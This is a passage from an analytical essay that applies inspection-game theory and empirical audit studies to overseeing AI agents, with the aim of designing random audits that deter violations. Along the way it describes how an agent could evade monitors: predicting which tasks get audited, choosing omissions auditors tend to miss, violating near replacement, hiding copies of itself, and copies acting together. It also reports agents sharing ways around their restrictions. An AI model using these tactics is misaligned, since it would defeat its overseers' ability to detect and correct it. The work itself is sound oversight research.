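The inspected party still has the advantage in this example because the inspector has only one visit. An overseer with exactly 50 audits has a similar problem if the agent learns of each audit as it happens, since every task after the fiftieth audit is safe from inspection. The overseer can avoid this by deciding randomly and separately whether to audit each task. The number of audits then varies, typically by about seven either way, but auditing one task doesn't change the chance of auditing the next. Von Stengel similarly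 suggests that treaties could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, and use a public random device.

### Whether the overseer will carry out the audits

Deterrence fails if the agent expects the overseer to skip its audits. The overseer has a reason to skip them, because audits cost money and find nothing when the agent behaves well. The game below illustrates this problem, assuming that an audit always detects a violation if there is one (*d* = 1). The first number in each cell is the overseer's payoff and the second is the agent's.

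| | Agent complies | Agent commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −1, 0 | −5, −4 |
| Overseer does not audit | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

An audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1. A violation does 10 units of harm if it goes undetected and 4 if an audit detects it. The agent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one.

Suppose first that both choose at the same time and neither can make binding promises. If the agent were sure to comply, the overseer would save money by not auditing. The agent would then do better to commit a violation, which would make auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when

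(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 0,

so the overseer audits one task in five. If *q* is the probability of a violation, the overseer is indifferent when

−1 − 4*q* = −10*q*,

so the agent commits a violation on one task in six. The overseer loses 1.67 per task on average.

Suppose the overseer raises the sanction from 4 to 9. The audit rate that leaves the agent indifferent falls from 1/5 to 1/10. But the violation rate *q* stays at 1/6, because it depends only on the overseer's payoffs, which haven't changed. This result, in which a heavier penalty lowers the audit rate but not the violation rate, is called the paradox of penalties. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, notes that some scholars have used it to argue that economic theory can't give clear predictions about law enforcement.

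Making audits less burdensome for the overseer works better in this game. If an audit lowers the overseer's payoff by ½ instead of 1, the violation rate falls from 1/6 to 1/12. A heavier penalty also helps if the overseer benefits from it directly. If it raised the overseer's payoff from each detected violation by 4, the violation rate would fall to 1/10.

The paradox also assumes the players are in equilibrium. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) reconsiders the paradox with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population according to how well they do. But for an agent that can work out its best response, the more important assumption is that the overseer can't commit to an audit rate.

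Michael Maschler studied an inspector who can commit in 1966. Suppose the overseer in the table announces that a random device will choose 21% of tasks for audit, and that it can't overrule the device. A violation is now worth

0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05

to the agent, so the agent complies. The overseer audits about as often as before, but it loses only 0.21 per task instead of 1.67, because there are no violations. If it raises the sanction to 9, it can lower the audit rate to 11% and lose only 0.11. With commitment, a heavier penalty saves the overseer money without bringing violations back.

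von Stengel shows that this holds for a broad class of inspection games. The inspector commits to the same probabilities it would have used without commitment, and the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. The inspected party's payoff is the same in both cases, so all the benefit of commitment goes to the inspector. Nor does commitment require the inspector to reveal the draw. von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds that the inspector spins in each period.

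Committing to audits is hard partly because they look wasteful when they work. An overseer that deters every violation will spend its whole audit budget without finding one, and someone may propose cutting the budget. An overseer can also lose the power to audit for other reasons, as the Federal Election Commission did when Congress ended its random audits of campaigns in 1979, a few years after they began.

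An AI developer may find it easier to commit to audits than a public agency does. It can set the audit budget aside in advance and have a program make the draws and start the audits. This would help only if the agent believed that the program was running and that the developer would act on the audits' findings. A record of completed audits and sanctions would be better evidence than an announcement.

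### Whether to hide the audit rate

An overseer might try to protect itself further by hiding the audit rate as well as the draw. An agent that doesn't know the rate will act on its best estimate. Suppose the overseer tosses a fair coin each month to decide whether to audit 2% or 8% of tasks. An agent that knows this, but not the result of the toss, should treat the chance of an audit on any one task as 5%.

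If *L* is 25 times *g*, hiding the monthly rate is better than announcing it, because a known rate of 2% wouldn't deter the agent. But announcing a constant 5% deters the agent as well as the hidden rate does, and gives the overseer one less secret to protect. The hidden rate also makes long runs of violations harder to catch. Fifty violations in one month all escape with probability 0.24, compared with 0.13 at a constant 5%. Most of these escapes happen in months when the rate is 2%.

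In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a model of applicants who can fake parts of an application. They argue that hiding the audit rate can't deter more faking than announcing it would at the same expected cost, provided applicants don't overestimate the rate. An overseer that made an agent expect 10% while auditing 5% would get extra deterrence without more audits, but only until the agent learned the true rate from past audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow that secrecy might help in cases their model leaves out, such as when agents dislike unknown odds more than known ones.

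When audits are too rare to deter violations everywhere, the overseer may do better by revealing more, as Wong's estimates for Jharkhand suggested. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares students preparing for an exam with drivers deciding whether to speed. If students find learning hard, an exam on unknown material may not persuade them to study at all, so the school should announce exactly what it will test. Students who learn easily do better with a vaguer standard, because they will study more than the exam covers.

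The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 tasks. Suppose every violation is worth *g* and the sanction is only 4 times *g*, so *pd* must be at least 1/5. With *d* at 0.8, 50 audits spread over all the tasks give a *pd* of 0.04, so the agent commits a violation on every task. If the overseer names the 50 tasks it will audit, the agent complies on those 50. But an audit rate of 25% is enough to deter violations, so the best policy here is to announce a group of 200 tasks and draw the 50 audits from it at random, keeping the draw secret. The agent then has no reason to commit a violation on any of the 200, although it still does so on the other 800.

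*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) develops this idea for policing. In its example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other half commit them unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so all 50 potential criminals commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half the population, only the 25 or so potential criminals with blue eyes commit crimes. Eye color is unrelated to crime in the example and only gives the police a way to concentrate their checks.

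Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police who want to minimise the number of crimes never need more than two groups, one checked more often than the other. On a graph of the crime rate against the rate of checks, checking everyone equally often gives a point on the curve, while dividing people into two groups gives an average on the straight line between two points of the curve. When that line runs below the curve, two groups are better than one, and adding a third can't improve on the best line. When no such line runs below the curve, the police should check everyone at the same rate.

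Belgian police in East Flanders told drivers in advance where and roughly when they would use radar, and moved these controls around fairly mechanically. Eeckhout and colleagues compared speeding on announced and unannounced stretches, using data from 2000 to 2003 on controls that affected 6.5 million cars and produced 206,146 tickets. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost. The study shows that publicity can be part of a sensible enforcement policy, though its estimate of the benefit depends on the model and on the value placed on a life.

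This approach works only if violations can't easily shift to other tasks. Eeckhout and colleagues assume that people can't switch groups to avoid a crackdown, and in their example the groups are defined by eye colour. An AI agent might be able to wait for an unaudited task that offers the same opportunity, in which case protecting 200 tasks would only shift the violations to the other 800. The overseer would also stop learning how the agent behaves on those 800. A crackdown is therefore mainly useful when a few kinds of task account for most of the possible harm. If the sanction is large enough to deter violations everywhere, an even audit rate is better.

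### Audits of Indonesian roads and Brazilian towns

In a randomised experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of a much higher audit rate in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for a random group of villages to be audited with certainty and had officials tell them so in advance. Engineers then estimated what each finished road should have cost, partly by digging into it to measure the materials. The gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending measured missing money without depending on the auditors.

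In villages without the extra audits, a little under 28% of the money was missing. A guaranteed audit reduced this share by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to help monitor the projects had little effect on average.

The fall is substantial, but about a fifth of the money still went missing even though officials knew that auditors were coming. In the deterrence condition, *d* may have been low because the auditors missed much of the theft, or *L* may have been low because officials didn't expect much punishment. Some of the apparent loss could also be measurement error. The experiment shows that raising *p* can reduce violations, but it didn't test a secret draw, because the villages knew whether they were in the audit group.

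Brazil's programme is closer to what an AI overseer might use. Since 2003 the federal government has held public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. Local officials know how the lottery works but can't know the result before the draw. In a 2018 study, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had already been audited with others that the lottery had picked for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action against corruption 20% more likely.

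Because the lottery was random, underlying differences between the towns are unlikely to explain the result. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to officials expecting worse consequences from corruption besides losing an election, such as a greater risk of prosecution. Officials seem to have learned from an audit that the sanction was real. Audits can therefore help an overseer whose agent doubts its announcements, although each one also gives the agent some evidence about how audits work.

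The 8% figure doesn't measure the full effect of the lottery, because the towns in the comparison group could also have been drawn, and the threat of an audit may already have reduced corruption there. Neither study is much help in predicting the size of the effect on AI systems, since officials care about things like shame and prison.

### Audit theory for strategic agents

Three papers from 2026 extend the basic theory to agents with several ways to cheat, groups of agents that respond in the worst way for the overseer, and language models in training. In the first, by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, applicants want a favorable decision from an automated classifier and can either earn it honestly or fake some of their information. A firm chooses the classifier, the detection rate for each kind of information, and the penalty, and applicants see all of these choices before they act.

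In their running example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2. Faking therefore saves 0.4, which they call the rent. An applicant gains 1 from acceptance and loses 1 if the firm catches the fake, so there is a difference of 2 between getting away with it and being caught. At a detection rate of 5%, the expected loss from detection is only 0.1 and the applicant fakes the assets. At 40%, it is 0.8 and the applicant earns the credential. Their central deterrence result, under linear costs, is that faking stops when

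detection rate × difference in outcome ≥ rent.

This is the condition derived above, with the rent in place of *g* and the difference in outcome in place of *g* + *L*. In the example, the firm needs a detection rate of at least 20%.

The condition is harder to satisfy when an agent has several ways to commit the same violation. An agent might leak data by email or in a code comment, so auditing only the emails won't stop it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that if agents have different, overlapping sets of routes and the firm has a fixed audit budget, choosing the best audit rates is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the firm can instead buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price, an efficient method can find the rates that best balance deterrence against cost.

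The firm also has to know the rents, which it may have to learn from the audits. With a single way to cheat, the total loss from learning over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T* when rents vary smoothly in a suitable way, but as *T*^(2/3) in the worst case. Over a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero in both cases, so the overseer can still succeed without knowing the agent's gains at the start. The result assumes that the firm meets new applicants each round. A long-lived agent could behave well for a while to make the overseer underestimate what it gains from violations.

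Ebrahimi and Franceschetti combine *p* and *d* into a single detection rate that the firm chooses. In their main model, the size of a fake doesn't affect the chance of catching it. They cap the penalty because otherwise a firm could deter everyone with extremely rare audits and an enormous penalty. When audits sometimes accuse honest applicants, a firm that isn't harmed by these mistakes prefers severe penalties and few audits, while someone who cares about the accused prefers milder penalties and more audits. An AI developer faces a similar choice if false alarms lead it to retrain or withdraw a model that did nothing wrong.

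In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a large group of agents that report private information to claim a payment. The overseer commits to an audit rate for each possible report. In the model, agents with several equally good responses choose the one that is worst for the overseer. This assumption is a sensible precaution for an overseer that can't rule out coordination among copies of an AI system.

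In one of their examples, half of the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An agent that falsely claims the higher amount pays a penalty of 4 if the overseer audits it. At an audit rate of *p*, a false claim is therefore worth 2 − 4*p* on average, which equals the 1 from an honest claim when the rate is 25%. At exactly that rate, the agents with the lower entitlement choose to lie, and the overseer's payoff is 0.25 per agent. Just above 25%, they tell the truth and the payoff is almost 1.875. There is no best rate, because the overseer can always gain a little by lowering the rate closer to 25%, but loses most of its payoff at 25% itself. This is a good reason to audit slightly more often than the condition requires.

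Das and colleagues' main theorem gives an efficient method for finding audit rates as close to optimal as desired. The optimal policy may tolerate some lying if stopping it would cost more than it saves. Under their assumptions, the overseer gains nothing from adjusting its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports. They also prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never leave the overseer worse off. This differs sharply from the paradox of penalties because the overseer here commits to its audit rates in advance.

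The theorem assumes that an audit always exposes a false report and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment. These assumptions matter most when the penalty equals the payment. Auditing every report then makes a false claim worthless to an agent with no honest alternative. But if audits catch only 80% of false reports, the claim keeps a fifth of its value even under full auditing. To remove that value, the overseer would have to raise the penalty to at least 1.25 times the payment.

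Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the theory directly to training AI. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send each answer for a closer check. Training may have given the solver some reason to produce answers that are persuasive but wrong. Let Ω be the benefit it gets from doing so, and *R* the difference in reward between an answer that passes an audit and one that fails. In the only equilibrium, the auditor checks answers with probability

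Ω/*R*.

This differs slightly from *g*/(*g* + *L*) because the solver keeps Ω even when the auditor catches it. The share of good answers in equilibrium depends only on the auditor's rewards. It is

(*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *f*),

where *c* is the reward for catching a bad answer, *a* is the cost of an audit and *f* is the penalty for a false alarm. Doubling *R* therefore halves the audit rate without improving the answers, so the paradox of penalties applies to AI training too. With *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.2, 75% of answers are good in equilibrium. Raising *c* to 4 increases this to about 93%.

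Agarwal and colleagues note that training may not settle at this equilibrium, because the two models adjust gradually and the equilibrium is generally unstable. They therefore add a controller that changes the rewards during training, trying different settings and favouring those that have produced good outcomes. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, the method reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. On LiveCodeBench, a separate coding test, hallucinations fell by 32% compared with training on a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. When they trained the solver alone, it stopped attempting almost every question, and the method avoided this problem.

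The basic model assumes that an audit always gives the correct verdict, though Agarwal and colleagues also analyse noisy verdicts. It also requires *R* to be larger than Ω, since otherwise even constant auditing wouldn't deter the solver. The developer can set *R* directly in training, which makes the sanction more reliable than a threat to withdraw a deployed model. But the experiments don't test what a secret draw can guarantee, because the auditor is a trained model that decides what to check after seeing the answer, and a solver could learn which answers it tends to let through. They also use a small model that makes mistakes in code and shows no sign of reasoning about its overseer. The results suggest that adjusting incentives for both models can improve training, but a more capable agent might anticipate the controller and act to steer the controller's next choice.

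## When random audits fail to deter

Random audits deter an agent when *pd*, the probability that an audit catches a given violation, is at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). An overseer can appear to meet this condition and still fail to deter the agent. The agent might work out which tasks the overseer will audit, or commit violations that auditors can't find. It might also gain so much from a single violation that no sanction outweighs the gain, or not care about the sanction.

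### Predicting the draw

An agent that learns only part of the draw can still get round most of the audits. Suppose the agent with 1,000 tasks recognises 40 of the 50 that the overseer will audit, perhaps because the overseer records extra detail on them and they run more slowly. It behaves well on those 40. The other 960 tasks contain only ten audits, so the audit rate on them is about 1%. With *d* at 0.8, the loss needed to deter a violation there rises from 24 times the gain to

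960/(10 × 0.8) − 1 = 119

times the gain.

The audits also stop measuring anything useful. If the agent commits a violation on all 960 tasks, the overseer finds eight on average. It then divides by 0.04, as it would for a fair sample, and estimates 200 violations.

The simplest defence is to choose at random which tasks to audit after the agent has acted. The overseer then needs to keep a record of each task where the agent can't change it. Otherwise, an agent that learns of an audit could alter the evidence before the auditor sees it.

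The overseer should also use a physical device to choose which tasks to audit, because people are bad at choosing at random. Most people who try to invent a series of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often. An auditor who picks tasks by hand may similarly leave a gap after each audit. If the auditor never picks any of the three tasks that follow an audited one, an agent that notices each audit as it happens can commit about 150 violations in 1,000 tasks at no risk. A more capable agent could exploit subtler habits, such as a reviewer's dislike of long files. Dice or a circuit that measures electronic noise would avoid these patterns. A pseudorandom generator is nearly as good, provided nobody steals the seed or works out how to predict its output.

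### Letting outsiders check the draw

If the overseer randomly selects tasks to audit in private, nobody else can tell whether the draw was fair. An overseer that wanted to save money or avoid an embarrassing finding could redraw until the task it wanted to avoid was not selected. An agent or regulator that suspects this has less reason to believe the announced audit rate.

Cryptographers have a solution called a commit-and-reveal scheme. In 1981 Manuel Blum described how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone, and an overseer can use the same idea for audits:

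1. Before the agent starts work, the overseer picks a long random number, the seed, and publishes its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the seed, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to the seed.
2. The agent does its 1,000 tasks. The overseer publishes a hash of the records, so that nobody can alter them later without being noticed.
3. The overseer publishes the seed, and anyone can check that it matches the hash from the first step.
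4. For each task, anyone can hash the seed together with the task's number and read the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. The overseer must audit the task if the fraction is below 0.05.

The overseer can't change the seed after seeing the agent's work, because a different seed would have a different hash. But it could choose a seed at the start that spares particular tasks from audit. About one seed in 170 would spare a given set of 100 tasks, and a computer could find one almost instantly. An agent that stole the seed on the first day would also know every task that was going to be audited.

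Both problems go away if the draw also depends on a public random number that nobody knows until the overseer has finalized the records, such as the winning numbers in the next national lottery. The overseer then hashes the seed, the lottery numbers and the task number together. Nobody can predict the draw from a stolen seed alone, and the overseer can't search in advance for a seed that gives a convenient result. The overseer could still refuse to publish the seed after seeing an unwelcome result, so the rules might require it to audit every task if the seed isn't published.

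An agent facing this scheme gains nothing from modelling its overseer better. To beat it, the agent would have to predict the lottery or tamper with the records, so the remaining risk is computer security. Better hacking skills could still weaken the scheme, but securing the one small system that stores the records and runs the draws is much easier than disguising thousands of tests.

Commit-and-reveal proves which tasks the overseer had to audit. It doesn't prove that the auditor looked carefully or would have recognised a violation.

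### Violations that auditors miss

Randomness protects *p* but does nothing for *d*. Suppose auditors find only one violation in ten and the sanction costs the agent five times its gain. To deter the agent, *pd* must be at least 1/6. Even if the overseer audits every task, *pd* is only 0.1, and a violation is worth

0.9*g* − 0.1 × 5*g* = 0.4*g*

to the agent on average. The overseer would need either a sanction of at least nine times the gain or better auditors.

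A low *d* is also hard to notice. An overseer that believes *d* is 0.8 when it is really 0.1 will underestimate the number of violations by a factor of eight. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it very well. From the outside, this trader looks as honest as a law-abiding one and more successful.

There is fairly direct evidence that *d* falls as the system under review improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. If these figures were values of *d* and the audit rate were 5%, the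 loss needed for deterrence would rise from about 28 times the gain to about 117 times. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to spot, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little better as a judge than a much smaller model when the answers came from strong models or the problems were very hard. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, levelled off at around 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

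Those models are now old, and none of them was trying to get a wrong answer past the judges. Deliberate violations might be harder to find than honest mistakes. But the judges only read the answers, while a real auditor can run the code, check the files and take more time.

A verifier also has to know enough about the subject to challenge an answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one model defend its answers against another's challenges to identify which answers deserve trust. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered very hard exam questions and the weaker Haiku 4.5 challenged it, the answers marked as trustworthy were right only 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the others. Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all, so a verifier that knows too little may lead the overseer to trust wrong answers. A capable verifier can help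 a great deal. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trusted answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the others.

Detection also depends on the type of violation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) asked models to judge worked solutions after the researchers had either inserted a made-up fact or deleted a necessary step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with a made-up fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step, not much more than the 2.0% of intact solutions it flagged. A judge can see a made-up fact in the text, but to notice a missing step it has to work out what should have been there. An agent that can choose how to mislead its overseer would presumably prefer leaving things out to making them up.

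Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured deliberate deception by having models play four games in which one side tries to thwart oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games in eleven. From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, even with the best number of intermediate models to help it. The success rates were:

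- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which the players try to identify a hidden killer;
- 10.0% in finding backdoors that another model had inserted into code;
- 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company;
- 51.7% in judging a debate between two models.

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in debate, so debate may not be the exception it appears to be. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did. Stronger models also inserted more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect. So in some kinds of work, *d* may not fall as models become more capable. The games are simple, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to, so the percentages are a poor guide to real oversight. They do suggest that an overseer should carefully choose its method of checking.

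An auditor can sometimes make up for lower ability by reading the agent's written reasoning. BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals*, from March 2025, describes an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4o caught more capable models cheating by reading the plans they wrote down. The models learned to hide those plans when OpenAI monitored them this way. By September 2026, written reasoning had become weaker evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI also wrote that if Astra tried to underperform on purpose without showing it, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

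Astra may still be better behaved than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of flags depends on *d* as well as the number of violations. If Astra misbehaved just as often as Sol and was half as likely to be caught, it would also have received half as many flags. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

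### Raising the detection probability

An overseer can keep the tasks that most tempt an AI to cheat in areas where it has reliable checks. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that accurate checks that need few resources and stand up to a system trained to exploit them exist only in formally grounded areas, such as mathematical proofs, program execution and the rules of games. A cleverer author doesn't make a proof checker easier to fool. But much of the work people want from AI, such as advice or research plans, has no such checker. Even in programming, a test can confirm that the code gives the right output without showing that it does nothing else.

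For other work, the overseer can combine auditors. Two auditors who each find 10% of violations, and whose mistakes are independent, together find

1 − 0.9² = 19%,

which is enough to deter the agent in the earlier example if they audit every task. But two auditors built from the same model will probably miss the same things. Agarwal and colleagues warn that auditors may also leave the work to one another, or follow one another into false alarms.

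The overseer can also measure *d* by planting, say, 100 known violations among the audited tasks and counting how many the auditors find. OpenAI similarly has AI auditors search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then tests whether its safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. The measured *d* covers only violations that the overseer or its tools can think of. A more capable agent might find ones that are harder to detect, so the true *d* could be lower.

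Of the quantities in the condition, *d* seems the most likely to fall as agents become more capable. Better auditors can offset this decline, but only if they improve about as fast as the agents they check.

### Violations that cannot be undone

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano describes when an overseer can safely rely on a system's average behaviour. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so the overseer cares only about how the system behaves over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation is not low-stakes if the system can seize control or corrupt its own training before the overseer can react.

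Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions a system makes before its overseer can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

ρ*k*√*T*.

If one decision can cause a loss of at most 1 and retraining takes 100 decisions, the bound on total loss over a million decisions is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound falls to 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can cause a loss of 10 million, the same bound allows an average loss of a million per decision over the first million decisions, which is too high to offer any protection.

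Random audits suit low-stakes work because a random sample is enough to estimate average behaviour. They also don't have to deter the agent, because the overseer can retrain it on the violations that audits find, and any they miss do limited harm in the meantime. A mathematical guarantee exists only for kinds of learning simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

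Good auditors are still needed when stakes are low. Christiano warns that in a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, AI could still cause great harm if people can't understand the steps. An overseer with a very low *d* in the deterrence condition gets little to retrain on, so damage can build up without any single disaster.

Irreversible violations are worse for the overseer because they can change *g*, *d* and *L* together. Suppose the agent values its remaining time in service at 100 units, so a sanction can take away at most that much. Deterring a violation worth 1 unit to the agent then requires *pd* to be at least 1/101, or about 1%. Deterring a violation that would free the agent from oversight, and is worth 10,000 units to it, requires at least 10,000/10,100, or about 99%.

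In this case the audit must also find the violation before it takes effect. An auditor who discovers the next day that an agent has escaped has nothing left to sanction, so a late discovery doesn't count towards *d*. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a milder form of this problem. The monitors work alongside the agent, which may complete an action before they raise a concern, and stopping the agent then "does not undo earlier actions".

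Engels and colleagues consider repeated occasions on which an AI could permanently escape control. If the AI escapes with probability *r* on each occasion, the probability that it is still under control after *n* occasions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 1%, this falls below half after 69 occasions. An overseer can therefore expect to keep control for longer by reducing the number of occasions as well as the risk on each.

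Sampling can't show that such a risk is small enough. If auditors find no violations in 50 random audits and *d* is 0.8, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 7%. To show a rate below one in a million, the overseer would need nearly four million clean audits.

The best response is to require approval for every irreversible action instead of auditing a random sample. For actions that fall between irreversible and easily reversed, the overseer can hold the agent's work briefly, select items at random and audit them before releasing anything. For example, an agent that has submitted a payment can't withdraw it after learning of an audit, but the bank hasn't sent the money yet. The agent has to choose what to do before it can know which items will be audited, and the overseer still has time to prevent harm.

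Holding work causes delays, which will tempt developers to exempt more and more of it. The overseer also has to know which actions are irreversible. A more capable agent may find a way to do lasting damage through actions that look routine, which the overseer would only sample.

### What counts as a sanction

The condition treats *L* as a number, but overseers don't know how much, if at all, an AI system would mind a particular sanction. How much it would mind depends on what the system wants.

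Suppose an agent cares only about its score on the current task. The threat of retraining next month or shutdown after the task would not deter it. The overseer could lower the score if an audit finds a violation, but it would also have to take away points the agent earned honestly, because cancelling only the gain leaves *L* at zero.

An agent with a long-term goal in the world has more to lose. If retraining would replace the goal, the agent loses nearly everything it could have achieved. It may lose much less from being shut down if other copies will carry on towards the same goal. Rolling the model back to an earlier version may hardly matter, because that version may have had the same goal. Reversing the effects of a violation, such as a change to some code, only takes away what the agent gained from it.

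An agent that shares its developer's goals might welcome retraining that corrects a fault. The threat of retraining would then not deter the agent, but the agent would also have little reason to commit a violation on purpose.

The overseer can't determine *L* by asking the agent, because an agent that understands the purpose of the question has a reason to claim that it fears a sanction that would barely affect it. A more capable agent might also reduce *L*, for instance by hiding a copy of itself or influencing how the developer trains its successor.

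The sanction also weakens as an agent nears its expected replacement. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of value from each day in service and would lose all its remaining days if an audit caught it. With *pd* at 0.04, deterring a violation worth 5 units takes a loss of 120 units, so the agent must expect at least 120 more days in service. If it expects its developer to replace it in 30 days, the threat deters only violations worth 1.25 units or less, and by its last day it has almost nothing to lose. This problem could become common because developers often replace their models, and a model may know this.

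Human employers face the same difficulty with staff who are about to retire. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying law enforcers enough that losing the job would cost them more than a bribe was worth. Part of that pay would be a pension that they would lose for misconduct. An AI developer could try something similar, such as promising to pursue some harmless goal of an agent's after its replacement if its record is clean. The agent would have to want something that the developer can safely provide, and believe that the developer will keep its word. Nobody knows whether either is true of any current system.

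### Agents that do not weigh consequences

An agent might have clear preferences and still act without weighing the expected gain against the expected loss. It might follow habits from training, or break a rule by accident because it misunderstood an instruction. Announcing a higher audit rate wouldn't change its behaviour in either case, just as a larger fine doesn't slow a driver who hasn't seen the speed limit.

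Audits can still shape such an agent through training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. If training rewards an undetected violation with *g* and penalises a detected one with *L*, the deterrence condition shows which way training pushes on average, even for an agent that can't plan.

Penalties approach their expected average only over many tasks. Suppose a model commits a violation on one training task in 1,000. With *pd* at 0.04, it is penalized about once in 25,000 tasks, and 24 violations go unpunished for each one penalized. The penalty then has to change the model at least as much as the 24 rewards combined. If the training method limits how much a single example can change the model, increasing *L* may have no further effect, and training will reinforce the violation overall. During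 training, frequent audits with moderate penalties are therefore safer than rare audits with enormous ones, even when *pdL* is the same.

A developer can also try to make the agent less inclined to commit violations. OpenAI trained its o3 model to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. In tests, the share of cases in which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautions that the model may have done better partly because it recognised the tests. If the training did make the model less inclined to scheme, it helps even when the model doesn't fear punishment.

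More capable agents will probably be better at weighing consequences, so this is one assumption that could hold better for them. But the same ability would help an agent notice when the condition fails, and an agent that had behaved well out of habit might then stop.

### Many violations at once

A developer may run thousands of copies of the same agent. Suppose 1,000 copies each commit one violation at once, with *pd* at 0.04. The overseer finds about 40 of them. If it can impose a separate sanction for each, the copies gain nothing by acting together, because the condition applies to each violation separately. But the overseer can retrain or withdraw the model only once, however many violations it finds.

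Suppose the copies share a goal and care about their total gain. If they commit violations one at a time and the overseer withdraws the model as soon as it catches one, they get away with 24 on average. A loss of 24 times the gain from one violation is enough to deter them, as before. If all 1,000 act at once, about 960 succeed before the overseer can respond. The overseer is almost certain to catch at least one, but deterring the copies now takes a loss of about 960 times the gain from one violation.

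An overseer can lower this figure by limiting how many tasks the copies can finish before audit results come back. With a limit of 25 tasks, the copies get away with at most 24 violations on average in each batch, and the overseer catches at least one 64% of the time. A loss of about 38 times the gain from one violation is then enough to deter them. The limit slows the work down, so it is most useful for tasks that could do serious harm.

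This calculation assumes that the overseer responds as soon as it catches a violation, which may not happen. In OpenAI's July 2026 security evaluation, METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents shared ways around their restrictions, which let others join in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises this wording as too mild and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem. When many agents are at work, a delay of a day or two between a warning and a response may matter more than the audit rate.

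If the copies all have the same weights and look for the same public event, they may act together without exchanging any messages for an auditor to find. Staggering updates or using different models for different tasks would make this harder, though models with similar training might still react alike.

### Audits that never take place

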